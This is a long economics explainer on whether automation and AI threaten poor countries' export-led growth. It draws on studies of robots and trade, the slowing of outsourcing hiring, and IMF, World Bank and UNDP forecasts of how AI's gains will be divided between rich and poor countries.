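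Even with better data on death rates, another objection would remain. Settlers brought schooling, skills and trading connections as well as property law, and any of these could have made their colonies rich. Edward Glaeser and three other economists argued in 2004 that education was the more basic cause. They added that indexes of institutions mostly record how governments have behaved, so a country whose dictator chooses not to seize factories scores as well as one whose constitution forbids it.

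South Korea fits their account. It was poor and under military rule when its exports took off in the 1960s, and it became a democracy in the late 1980s, after two decades of fast growth. But Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with North Korea, and the comparison shows that policy towards property mattered a great deal from the start. South Korea's generals let firms keep their profits, while North Korea's government abolished private firms.

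Good institutions and investment seem to encourage each other. Firms need some assurance before they will build, and a country with many exporters has more people who want reliable courts and more tax revenue to pay for them. If so, a low-income country could begin as China did, with credible promises to a few investors in one place, and improve its institutions more broadly later. Ethiopia began that way too, but because of the war it lost its preferential access to the American market within seven years of breaking ground at Hawassa.

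## Is automation taking away poor countries' export jobs?

A country with peace, a good port and reliable power can still lose an export factory if a machine somewhere else does the work for less. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle that worker costs $65,000 a year, so the robot saves the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot would lose the employer $48,000, and low wages protect the job as long as machines stay expensive.

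### How long do low wages protect a job?

The robot's cost has to fall by a factor of 25 before a factory in Lilongwe would buy one. If the cost halves every three years, that takes about 14 years. By the same arithmetic, Coefficient Giving estimates that a country where machines are ten times less cost-effective relative to labour would automate about ten years after rich countries do.

Exporters have less time because their customers can buy goods made by robots in other countries. Suppose shipping what the Lilongwe worker makes in a year to the United States costs $2,000, so an American buyer pays $4,000 in total. If other costs are equal, the buyer will switch once a robot in the United States can do the same work for less than $4,000. This will happen before a robot is cheaper than the worker for a factory in Malawi.

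| How fast the robot's cost falls from $50,000 | Years until American buyers switch ($4,000) | Years until Malawian factories automate ($2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 41 | 52 |
| Halves every three years | 11 | 14 |
| Halves every year | 4 | 5 |

The slowest of these rates comes from the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank. VOA reported that the institute expected robots in American furniture factories to become cheaper than Kenyan workers around 2033, as robot costs fell by about 6% a year and Kenyan wages rose.

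Some robot prices have since fallen much faster. Jiang (2025), in *China's robot makers boost output but struggle to lift profits*, reported that SCARA arms, which quickly pick up and place parts, sold for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) in late 2025, roughly half the price of a year earlier. A small six-axis arm, a common type on production lines, cost just over 20,000 yuan (about $2,800). These robots are at the cheap end of the market. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, which works out to about $31,000 per robot.

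A $2,800 robot arm that lasts several years costs less per year than a worker in Lilongwe, yet few factories there have bought one. The arm is only part of the expense. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) cites a 2012 estimate that fitting a robot into a production line costs another 40% to 150% of its purchase price. That percentage is probably now much higher for the cheapest arms, because a fall in the price of arms doesn't make engineers' time cheaper. Engineers who can do the work are also harder to find in Malawi than in America.

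Part of the recent price drop may also be a one-off. Jiang quotes an industry executive who says that prices are falling faster than costs, and several Chinese robot makers are losing money. According to figures in *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (Li, 2026), the average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, while the average cost of making one fell by only 15%. Unitree can't keep cutting prices this fast unless it finds much cheaper ways to build the robots, although its smallest model now starts at under $4,000.

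### Why export jobs matter for growth

The number of jobs at risk matters less than how such jobs helped earlier exporters develop. Under Development, a newsletter about economic development, notes that South Korea's income per head rose from $100 to more than $35,000 within a lifetime, as the country exported first wigs and plywood, then clothing, ships and steel, and eventually cars and semiconductors. Customers within a poor country are too few and too poor to support industries of that size. Exports also earn the foreign currency a country needs to buy machinery. A country can borrow the currency instead, but it may then default, as Sri Lanka did in 2022.

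Exporting can also make firms better at their work. Researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt, and the ones that sold abroad earned 16% to 26% more profit. They wove better rugs on the same looms because foreign buyers were demanding and told them what was wrong. Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, argues that automation threatens this kind of learning even where exports survive, because fewer workers pass through the factories and carry their skills elsewhere. If Desh Garments had been highly automated, it would have trained far fewer of the people who went on to run Bangladesh's other clothing firms.

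### Factory jobs that peak too early

Manufacturing's share of jobs in developing countries was falling long before AI. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, studied 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. As a country grows richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing rises and then falls. Over the whole period, that share typically peaked at close to 20%, at an income of about $5,500 per head in 1990 dollars. But after 2000, the average country's share was 11.7 percentage points lower than a country with the same income and population would have had in the 1950s.

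Manufacturing now also peaks at a lower income. In 1990 prices, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden had reached $9,000 to $11,000 per head when their manufacturing began to shrink, according to BRICS Magazine's *Postindustrial False Start*. Brazil had reached $5,000 and India $2,000.

Better technology explains this well in rich countries. Suppose factory productivity rises 10% relative to the rest of the economy, so the relative price of factory goods falls by about 10%, and people respond by buying 5% more. Because each worker now makes 10% more, factories need about 5% fewer workers to meet that demand. This fits rich countries, where manufacturing output has held up well.

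A small developing country sells at the world price, which its own factories barely affect. If those factories become more productive while the price stays the same, they earn more and should expand. If foreign factories become more productive, the world price falls, and a local firm that has not improved loses money. Rodrik therefore thinks trade did more than technology at home to shrink manufacturing in developing countries. Many had built up industries behind high tariffs, and those industries shrank when the tariffs came down. Asian countries and others that were good at exporting manufactures largely avoided this decline.

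Industrial robots cannot have started this decline, because manufacturing was already shrinking in many developing countries in the 1980s. But Rodrik's account explains how robots could continue it. If robots in Ohio or Guangdong lower the world price of chairs, a Kenyan workshop that makes chairs becomes less profitable, even if it uses no robots and exports no chairs.

Successful exporters can also gain fewer jobs than they expected. Bangladesh's clothing exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, but employment in the industry stayed flat. Higher prices account for some of the growth, so output per worker did not triple. Still, a country that repeated Bangladesh's recent export growth from a small base would gain far fewer jobs than Bangladesh did in the 1980s and 1990s.

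### What robots have done to trade

The best-known attempt to use robots to bring factory work back to rich countries failed. Adidas opened automated "Speedfactories" in Ansbach, Germany, and in Atlanta, designed to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers, compared with more than 1,000 at a typical factory in Asia. In November 2019 the company announced it would close both and use some of their technology at suppliers in Asia. The Speedfactories were only an experiment, since Adidas was making roughly 400 million pairs a year at the time.

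One company's experience is weak evidence about other companies, and the statistical studies disagree. Faber found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico. Mexican regions specialised in different export industries before robots spread, so they later faced different amounts of competition from American robots. Faber compared employment growth across regions between 1990 and 2015. American firms might have bought robots because of problems in Mexico, so Faber used robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in the United States. In a region with average exposure, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without American robots. This amounts to about 270,000 jobs nationally, and machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions.

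The national figure is less certain than the regional one, because the differences between regions overstate Mexico's total loss if less exposed regions picked up some of the lost work. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler also found that American robots slowed Mexican exports between 2004 and 2014. They estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase, would cut growth in exports per worker by 6.7%. But they found no overall fall in wage employment.

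Studies of more countries find that robots increase trade with poorer countries. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) used about two decades of data on rich countries' industries. When an industry used 10% more robots per worker, its imports from less developed countries rose by 6.1%, mainly because it bought more parts and components. Its exports to those countries rose by 11.8%. Suppliers in poorer countries therefore sold more, but manufacturers there that competed with rich countries' products faced more imports.

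Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used patent texts to identify which tasks robots had become able to do, and so which firms had new reasons to buy them. Firms that adopted robots bought more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, Shoring Patterns, and Employment*, found that in 35 countries, industries that adopted robots faster grew faster, and their purchases from domestic and foreign suppliers rose by nearly the same proportion.

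| Study | Where the robots were | What happened in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Faber | United States, 1990–2015 | About 270,000 fewer jobs in Mexico |
| Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler | United States, 2004–14 | Slower growth in Mexican exports, no overall loss of wage jobs |
| Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers | Rich countries, about two decades | More exports to rich countries, and even more imports from them |
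| Stapleton and Webb | Spain, 1990–2016 | More sales to Spanish firms, more Spanish subsidiaries |
| Dijkstra and Wacker | 35 countries, decade to 2018 | Foreign suppliers' sales grew in line with the industry |

Whether a firm automates or moves work abroad first explains much of the disagreement. Both have large up-front costs. Spanish firms that bought robots before moving work abroad became more productive, and could then afford to set up abroad for the tasks robots couldn't do. Firms that already bought a lot from lower-income countries used their robots partly for tasks that foreign workers had been doing. They did not cut their imports from those countries, but those countries' share of their imports fell.

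The Mexican and cross-country findings can both be right. Robots seem to help countries that sell parts and hurt those that assemble the final product. Mexico's export factories were set up to assemble American parts into finished goods, and robots took over assembly work. Mexico also depends heavily on American firms that had moved work abroad before they bought robots. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers' cross-country result disappears when they look only at the United States, where more robots did not lead to more imports from developing countries.

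This is bad news for low-income countries, since sewing and final assembly are usually the first export jobs a poor country gets. The encouraging studies also provide little evidence about these countries. Stapleton and Webb's "lower-income" group covers Latin America and all other countries outside the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, so it includes China. China was far better placed than a low-income country like Malawi to sell parts to a Spanish factory that had just bought robots.

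Poor countries may keep export jobs in clothing and footwear longer than jobs in car parts, because clothing and footwear have been hard to automate. Textiles, clothing and leather goods were among the least automated industries in Spain up to 2016. But these studies cover only the period before robot makers began using modern AI to let machines see and handle varied objects. Most robots in that period repeated a programmed movement.

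### New evidence from Vietnam and China

Poor countries can also buy robots. In Vietnam, the number of robots per manufacturing worker grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022. Arias, César and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, found that one extra robot per thousand workers raised employment in a Vietnamese district by 6% to 9% and hourly wages by 2% to 4%. Vietnamese factories sell to the whole world, so when robots lowered their costs, they could win enough new orders to need more workers. Businesses that did not use robots, such as builders and shops, also hired more people.

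The gains went mostly to workers with medium or high skills, while many low-skilled workers lost formal jobs and moved into informal work or to other districts. People also moved into the districts with more robots, so the share of residents with jobs did not change. The estimates compare districts and do not measure Vietnam's national gain.

These gains make it harder for other countries to follow Vietnam. Earlier exporters passed on low-wage work as their own wages rose, but if Vietnamese factories can use robots to stay competitive, they have less reason to do the same. Chinese manufacturers have also mostly responded to rising wages by upgrading, and China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China also became a net exporter of robots that year for the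 first time. Jiang's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter of industrial robots* describes a robot maker that has followed Chinese manufacturers abroad and plans to expand in South-East Asia, starting with Vietnam.

Factories may also be returning to rich countries. The federation, whose members sell robots, reports more relocation to high-wage economies and expects it to increase demand for automation. Such returns were rare in 2014. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate of 300 cases of work returning to the United States that year, when American companies had more than 25,000 foreign affiliates. *Robotization, Multinational Production and Country Welfare* (2026) finds that countries with more robots have more production abroad and more foreign-owned production at home, but that their domestic production grows faster. The paper counts this as reshoring,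 even though no foreign factory has to close. A low-income country could miss out on export jobs in the same way, if firms expand factories at home instead of building them abroad.

### Call centres and software

Services once looked like a way around these problems, because a programmer in India can sell to a customer in Ohio without a port. India's technology services industry earned $283 billion last year and employs 5.8 million people. Call centres and back offices in the Philippines earn about $40 billion a year, more than 8% of GDP, and employ 1.9 million people. Cheng notes that Kenya plans to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and that Rwanda has been building internet infrastructure since 2013 to attract this kind of work.

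Jobs that can be done entirely on a computer, with results that are easy to check, are also the easiest to automate with AI. Low wages protect these jobs from automation for much less time than they protect factory work. Under Development estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls 10 to 50 times a year. Suppose AI has just become cheap enough to replace an office worker in Seattle. Someone doing the same job in Lilongwe for about a thirty-second of the pay would stay cheaper than AI for only 11 to 18 months. In practice, firms also pay people to supervise the AI and correct its mistakes, and that cost falls more slowly.

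In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Investors expected rapid change, and the world's largest call-centre company lost more than a quarter of its market value in one morning. Since then, the number of jobs in the main exporting countries has kept growing, but hiring has slowed sharply.

India's biggest technology services firms hired about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and about 120,000 in 2025. The share of the industry's workers who are under 30 fell from 60% to 51% in three years. Overhiring during the pandemic explains some of the drop, but nobody has separated its effect from that of AI. The industry's revenue is growing by about 6% a year, but its workforce by only 2%.

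Call centres and back offices in the Philippines added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Under Development. Their annual job growth slowed from more than 8% to about 4% over that period.

Job advertisements show the effect of AI more clearly, because employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people. Hiring slowed less at local firms without foreign customers, perhaps because they have been slower to adopt AI. If so, their hiring may slow further as they adopt it.

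The World Bank also finds that from 2012 to 2023 the industries most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries. This is weak reassurance, because most of that period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Even small losses could hurt. In Kenya, the report finds, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of growth.

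AI could also create work for poor countries. Better machine translation would let people sell services to customers whose language they don't speak. In an experiment with about 5,000 customer service agents, an AI assistant made the newest workers 34% more productive, which should help countries with many inexperienced staff. But the same tools are lowering pay for some work. Rates for translation on the freelance site Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared. Translators can't charge much more for a better translation when customers can get a passable one almost free.

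### What else could poor countries sell?

Some developing countries are selling the hardware that AI needs. Chips, electronics and other goods used for AI rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries exported about a third of these goods by value. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand led the group, and all five were already large electronics exporters.

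Under Development judges the alternatives open to other countries by whether they earn foreign currency, employ many people and let workers become more productive over time. Factories did all three at once for South Korea. Hosting data centres creates few jobs, since even a very large site employs only 100 to 200 people.

Data labellers in Nairobi, Manila and elsewhere mark up images and rate chatbot answers so that AI models can learn from them. The work needs little training, so companies can quickly move it to wherever people will do it for less. In the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro, pay per task halved after 2022 when the platform Remotasks moved projects to Kenya, Nigeria and Venezuela. In March 2024 Remotasks closed in Kenya and Nigeria too. Demand is now moving towards doctors, lawyers and other specialists, most of them in rich countries. The AI company xAI laid off about 500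 general annotators in September 2025 and hired specialist tutors.

**Farm processing.** Farm exports are safer, because people will keep buying cocoa and mangoes and AI cannot grow them without land. Kenya's cut-flower industry earns more than $800 million a year and employs well over 100,000 people. Processing adds value but creates few jobs. Madagascar grows about 100,000 tons of lychees a year and exports a fifth of them, and the organisation Exporters Without Borders is backing founders who want to freeze-dry the rest. Under Development predicts that this will at best produce a $5 million plant with a few hundred workers, in a country of 30 million people.

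African countries earned $42.6 billion from tourism in 2024, about a seventh of what India earns from technology services. If AI makes rich countries richer, people there will probably travel more. But Rwanda can charge $1,500 for a day with gorillas only because there are so few gorillas, and hotel staff cannot keep increasing the number of guests they serve the way factory workers can increase the number of shirts they make. In small island economies, more than half of each tourist's spending goes abroad to pay for imported food, foreign-owned hotels and foreign airlines.

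People in poor countries can also migrate to where the jobs are. Economists found that workers of the same age, sex and schooling earn about four times as much in the United States as at home for the median country studied, and more than 16 times as much for Yemen. No plausible improvement in a Yemeni factory would raise wages that fast. Migrants sent about $654 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than those countries received in foreign investment or aid. Remittances are also steadier than foreign investment. In the pandemic, recorded remittances fell by 1.6%, while foreign investment in poor countries other than China fell by more than 30%.

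Much of that money goes to middle-income countries such as India and Mexico, and families spend most of it on housing and daily needs. The Philippines has sent workers abroad on a large scale since 1974 but has not had an industrial take-off. It receives about $40 billion a year from them, roughly what its call centres and back offices earn. Remittances can also hurt other exporters by pushing up the currency. Migrants who return with skills can do more for growth, as engineers from Silicon Valley did when they helped start Taiwan's chip industry.

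Migration also depends on voters in other countries. Britain opened its skilled-worker visa to care workers in 2022 and recruited more than 220,000 from abroad. It stopped care workers from bringing their families in 2024 and closed the route to new overseas applicants in mid-2025, when the sector still had more than 100,000 vacancies. Rich countries will need more carers as their populations age, and automation is likely to take longer to replace nurses than call-centre agents. But if AI takes over office work in those countries, more of their own citizens may want the care jobs.

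## Which countries gain most from AI, now and in forecasts?

A country can gain from AI by using it, or by selling the equipment that others need to build and run it. Rich countries use AI far more than poor ones. Most export orders for the equipment go to Taiwan and South Korea, though Vietnam, Malaysia and a few other middle-income countries are also doing well. Low-income countries have so far gained little either way. Most forecasters expect AI to make both rich and poor countries richer, but rich countries by more.

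### Who uses AI

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's World Development Report. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so roughly one person in 600 there used ChatGPT.

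These estimates come from website traffic, so they miss most AI use in China, where few people use ChatGPT. They may also overstate use in rich countries, because they can count someone with several devices more than once. Neither error could explain a 36-fold difference in use between internet users in the richest and poorest groups.

Much personal use of AI adds nothing to output, so use by firms matters more for growth. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed firms in the United States and six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand) about chatbots and more advanced uses, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

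| Share of firms using | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

The gap between countries is much smaller among small firms than among large ones, and it is widest for AI agents in large firms. The gap among large firms matters for catch-up growth because they do most of the exporting.

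The survey probably overstates AI use in poor countries. None of the six countries surveyed is low-income, and the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

Firms don't need much equipment to start using AI. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand already use it, mostly through chatbots on mobile phones. Using it well is harder. When small businesses in Kenya got access to an AI business mentor, those already doing well improved, while the weaker ones did worse. The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while the stronger owners asked for advice that did. Better-managed firms are also more likely to adopt AI. AI may therefore help badly run firms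 least, even though they have the most to gain from better management.

### Who receives the orders and investment

Countries that make AI hardware grew faster in the first quarter of 2026 than the IMF had forecast. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, compared with the 1.8% the fund had expected.

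The gap remained in the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The fund raised its forecasts for several hardware suppliers, including Mexico (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). It now expects Taiwan to grow by 10.7% in 2026, Vietnam by 8.4%, Malaysia by 5.2% and South Korea by 3.3% (IANS, *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers*, 2026). Growth in Vietnam and Malaysia would narrow their gap with the United States, which the fund expects to grow by 2.3%. Taiwan and South Korea are already rich, so their growth would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

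Few countries trade AI computing hardware on a large scale. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in it, while China and the United States account for more than 75% of net imports and 57% of the data centres built since 2024. IMF staff also found that this trade has grown relative to world GDP more because of higher prices than larger volumes. Higher prices enrich existing producers but don't directly create factories elsewhere, and poor countries that have to import the hardware pay more for it.

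Some AI investment reaches developing countries. Data centres took more than a fifth of the world's spending on new foreign investment projects in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. Developing countries also have about 3,600 AI start-ups. According to the World Bank, 72% of them adapt existing AI for other businesses, and less than 1% build new models.

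The IMF warns that income gaps between countries could widen, because many low-income countries import energy and sell almost nothing to the AI industry. But the war in the Middle East would have caused much of the harm to these countries even without an AI boom.

India imports energy and exports few chips, but the IMF still expects strong growth there because of domestic demand and services. If investors decide they have overestimated AI's profits, the IMF expects spending on AI infrastructure to slow sharply, and hardware exporters would then lose the most.

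### Exposure

Most forecasts start from "exposure", the share of a country's work that AI could do or help with. Researchers break each occupation into tasks or abilities, judge how far AI can handle them, and count the people working in each occupation. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of highly exposed jobs at about 60% in rich countries, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Exposure is lower in poor countries because more people there farm, work in construction or sell goods in small shops, and chatbots can't do manual work such as weeding a field.

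Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that AI would affect around 40% of the world's jobs, which would be "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). An exposed worker may become more productive or lose her job, so the 40% figure doesn't show whether AI is good or bad for workers.

The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It also estimates that generative AI could make workers much more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. By these estimates, developing countries have 3.6 jobs in which AI could make workers much more productive for every job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries.

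Some evidence suggests that low exposure to AI has protected jobs. A study of online job adverts in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025 found that adverts for the roles AI can most easily replace fell in rich countries after ChatGPT's release. In developing countries the effect was small and not statistically significant, although hiring for export services such as India's has slowed. Online adverts miss many jobs in poor countries, because many workers there find work through people they know.

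Low exposure to AI also limits a country's potential gains. If AI cut the cost of all exposed work by a quarter, total labour costs would fall by 15% in a country where 60% of the work is exposed, but by only 6.5% in one where 26% is.

Exposure to AI is a poor guide to how much people use it. Jobs in high-income countries are about three times as exposed as jobs in low-income countries, but internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT. Cerutti and colleagues' measure of exposure also wouldn't rise as AI improved, because it counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation. About half of all occupations would count as highly exposed whether AI could do a tenth of their work or all of it.

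### What the forecasters expect

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will take over by the saving on each task. Cerutti and colleagues describe two estimates for the United States that use this method and reach very different results. Daron Acemoglu assumed that firms would profitably hand 4.6% of tasks to AI within ten years and save 27% of the labour cost on each. Since labour is a little over half of all costs, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could do 60% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for half of those, and that it would save 40% of the labour cost. The same calculation gives a gain of almost 7%.

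Cerutti and colleagues, who work at the IMF, took a high and a low benchmark for this gain and scaled them for each region of the world:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (region's preparedness × region's exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × region's access

Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access stands for the supply of chips, data and computing power, which the economists set to 1 everywhere in their main scenarios. In construction and services sold within a country, low-income countries score 0.47 on exposure and 0.35 on preparedness, compared with 0.67 and 0.77 for the United States. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives low-income countries a productivity gain about 32% as large as the American one. If they were as well prepared as the United States, their gain would still be only 70% as large,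 because fewer of their workers have exposed jobs.

Cerutti and colleagues fed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. After ten years, world output is 1.3% higher in the low scenario and nearly 4% higher in the high one. American output rises by 1.9% in the low scenario and 5.6% in the high one, and output in low-income countries rises by roughly half as much as in rich ones. Another scenario halves access to AI for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, to represent limits on exports of chips and other technology. The American gain is then more than three times the gain in low-income countries.

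These differences would barely change the income gap. If the United States gained 5.6% and a country with a twenty-fifth of its income gained 2.8%, the ratio of their incomes would rise from 25 to about 25.7. The difference in their gains is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. At the slower of the two convergence rates measured for the 2000s and 2010s, a country that poor would tend to grow about 1.3 points a year faster than the United States, so in this forecast AI would slow catch-up growth but not stop it.

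The World Bank forecasts that the effects could be larger. It applied the same basic method to 52 countries, using current exposure and current AI use, and found that productivity gains in rich countries would be more than double those in developing ones. It also projected that, without AI, rich countries would grow by 1.2% a year during the 2020s and developing ones by 4.1%. In the most optimistic case, AI raises these rates to 3.6% and 4.9%. Developing countries' growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, and it would be smaller still per person, because their populations grow faster.

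The World Bank also modelled how many people will use AI. In its main scenario, use spreads as the internet did, and the gap between high-income and developing countries grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The bank concludes that AI will very probably increase inequality between countries. But in the same scenario the gap shrinks to 20 points by 2055, when 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% in developing ones use AI. The gap is wider in 2035 because rich countries adopt AI faster and developing ones have not yet caught up. Even a temporary widening can matter, because firms that start late may lose customers to competitors.

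Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, built a model of 76 economies that trade with one another. A country that uses little AI can still benefit when its suppliers use it and cut their prices, but its own exporters have to match the lower prices or lose sales. It may also learn how to use AI from trading partners that are ahead. The economists found that relying on other countries' AI brings only moderate gains, because the country becomes less competitive. In their central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head, and already rich countries tend to gain more.

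The detailed results cover only members of the OECD and the G20, none of which is a low-income country. The estimates for the rest of the world are rougher and mainly serve to complete the model.

The World Trade Organization estimates, in a figure quoted by the World Bank, that AI could raise world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. AI could speed up customs checks, help firms plan deliveries and translate between buyers and sellers. This could help landlocked or distant exporters, who lose much of their sale price to delays and transport. But a rise in total trade doesn't show which countries' trade would grow, and the boom in AI hardware has so far favoured countries that already exported electronics.

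| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues | Gains depend on exposure, preparedness and access | American output up 1.9–5.6% in ten years, low-income countries' up by roughly half as much as rich countries' |
| World Bank | Exposure and use stay at current levels | Up to 2.4 points more growth a year in rich countries and 0.8 in developing ones |
| Filippucci and colleagues | AI spreads at the pace of computers and the internet | 0.1–0.95 points more growth a year in income per head, in OECD and G20 countries |

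The forecasts aren't fully independent, because Cerutti and colleagues and *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) study of 56 economies, both used the IMF's preparedness index. Countries score higher on the index if they have good internet connections, schooling and regulation, which rich countries tend to have. Multiplying AI's benefits by such an index will almost always give rich countries larger gains. The ChatGPT figures suggest that better-prepared countries do gain more for now, but the forecasts can't test this because their formula assumes it.

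### A lifeline or a new divergence?

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in August 2026 that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline". The bank argued that AI could let them do in a decade what might have taken a century, if governments act quickly. Eight months earlier, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had warned that AI could drive countries apart as the Industrial Revolution did. Its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific made this argument in *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025).

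The World Bank argues that AI can help poor countries by supplying some of the knowledge of doctors, engineers and agricultural advisers, who are scarce there. This doesn't require the most advanced AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of a given amount of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents, and models of that capability can run on a phone without an internet connection.

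Some of the applications work. In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils who used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, gained roughly an extra year's worth of learning, and the tutor cost about $5 per pupil to run. In a trial at 40 health facilities in Kenya, women who could ask a messaging service questions about pregnancy learned more and sought care more often. That service now uses a Swahili AI model. The forecasts in the table may miss part of this benefit, because better-taught children earn more as adults, long after most of these forecasts end.

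Other applications have done worse outside the laboratory. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. Even the largest models perform much worse in African languages than in English or French. Only 0.2% of research articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care.

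Schellekens accepts that AI could help poor countries catch up, but expects "centrifugal forces" that widen the gap between countries to dominate. Rich countries can afford to retrain workers who lose their jobs, and their governments can check the AI systems they buy. Poorer countries often lack the money and staff for either, and may come to depend on foreign systems they can't inspect. He also cites Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's finding that earlier technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people used them grew. AI seems to fit this pattern. Chatbots reached Nigeria and the United States at about the same time, but large American firms are three times as likely to use AI agents as large firms in the World Bank's six developing countries.

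The two positions are partly compatible because the World Bank compares developing countries with how they would do without AI, while the UNDP compares them with rich countries. A country whose growth rises by one percentage point because of AI is better off than it would have been, but it still falls behind if growth in rich countries rises by two. The World Bank also predicts a wider gap between countries, so the two organisations disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest.

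The World Bank emphasises how few jobs in developing countries AI can automate, while Schellekens emphasises that the exposed ones include call centre and factory jobs, through which poor countries have caught up in the past. Both can be right, because these export jobs are only a small share of employment.

The larger disagreement is about whether governments will quickly provide the electricity, internet connections, skills and better institutions that the World Bank's optimism depends on. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack a dependable internet connection. The World Bank and its partners aim to connect 300 million people in the region to electricity by 2030, which would help, but few governments there have built infrastructure that fast before.

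The World Bank's claim about doing a century's work in a decade is also hard to reconcile with its own projections. In its most optimistic case, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to developing countries' growth, which would leave them about 8% richer after ten years than without AI. The claim is easier to believe for some services, such as access to medical advice, than for incomes.

A BIS bulletin, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), forecasts that rich countries will gain more in the near term, but that long-term convergence is possible if emerging markets become better prepared. It also finds large differences among emerging markets, so an average for developing countries may describe few of them well.

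### Forecasts and AI progress in 2026

Most of these forecasts rely on evidence about older AI. Cerutti and colleagues measure exposure with an index from 2021, which predates ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel based their 40% saving partly on experiments with ChatGPT-3.5 and an early coding assistant, which helped people with short pieces of writing or code. AI models in 2026 can complete much longer tasks on their own, and 24% of the American firms in the World Bank's survey already use agents or automated processes.

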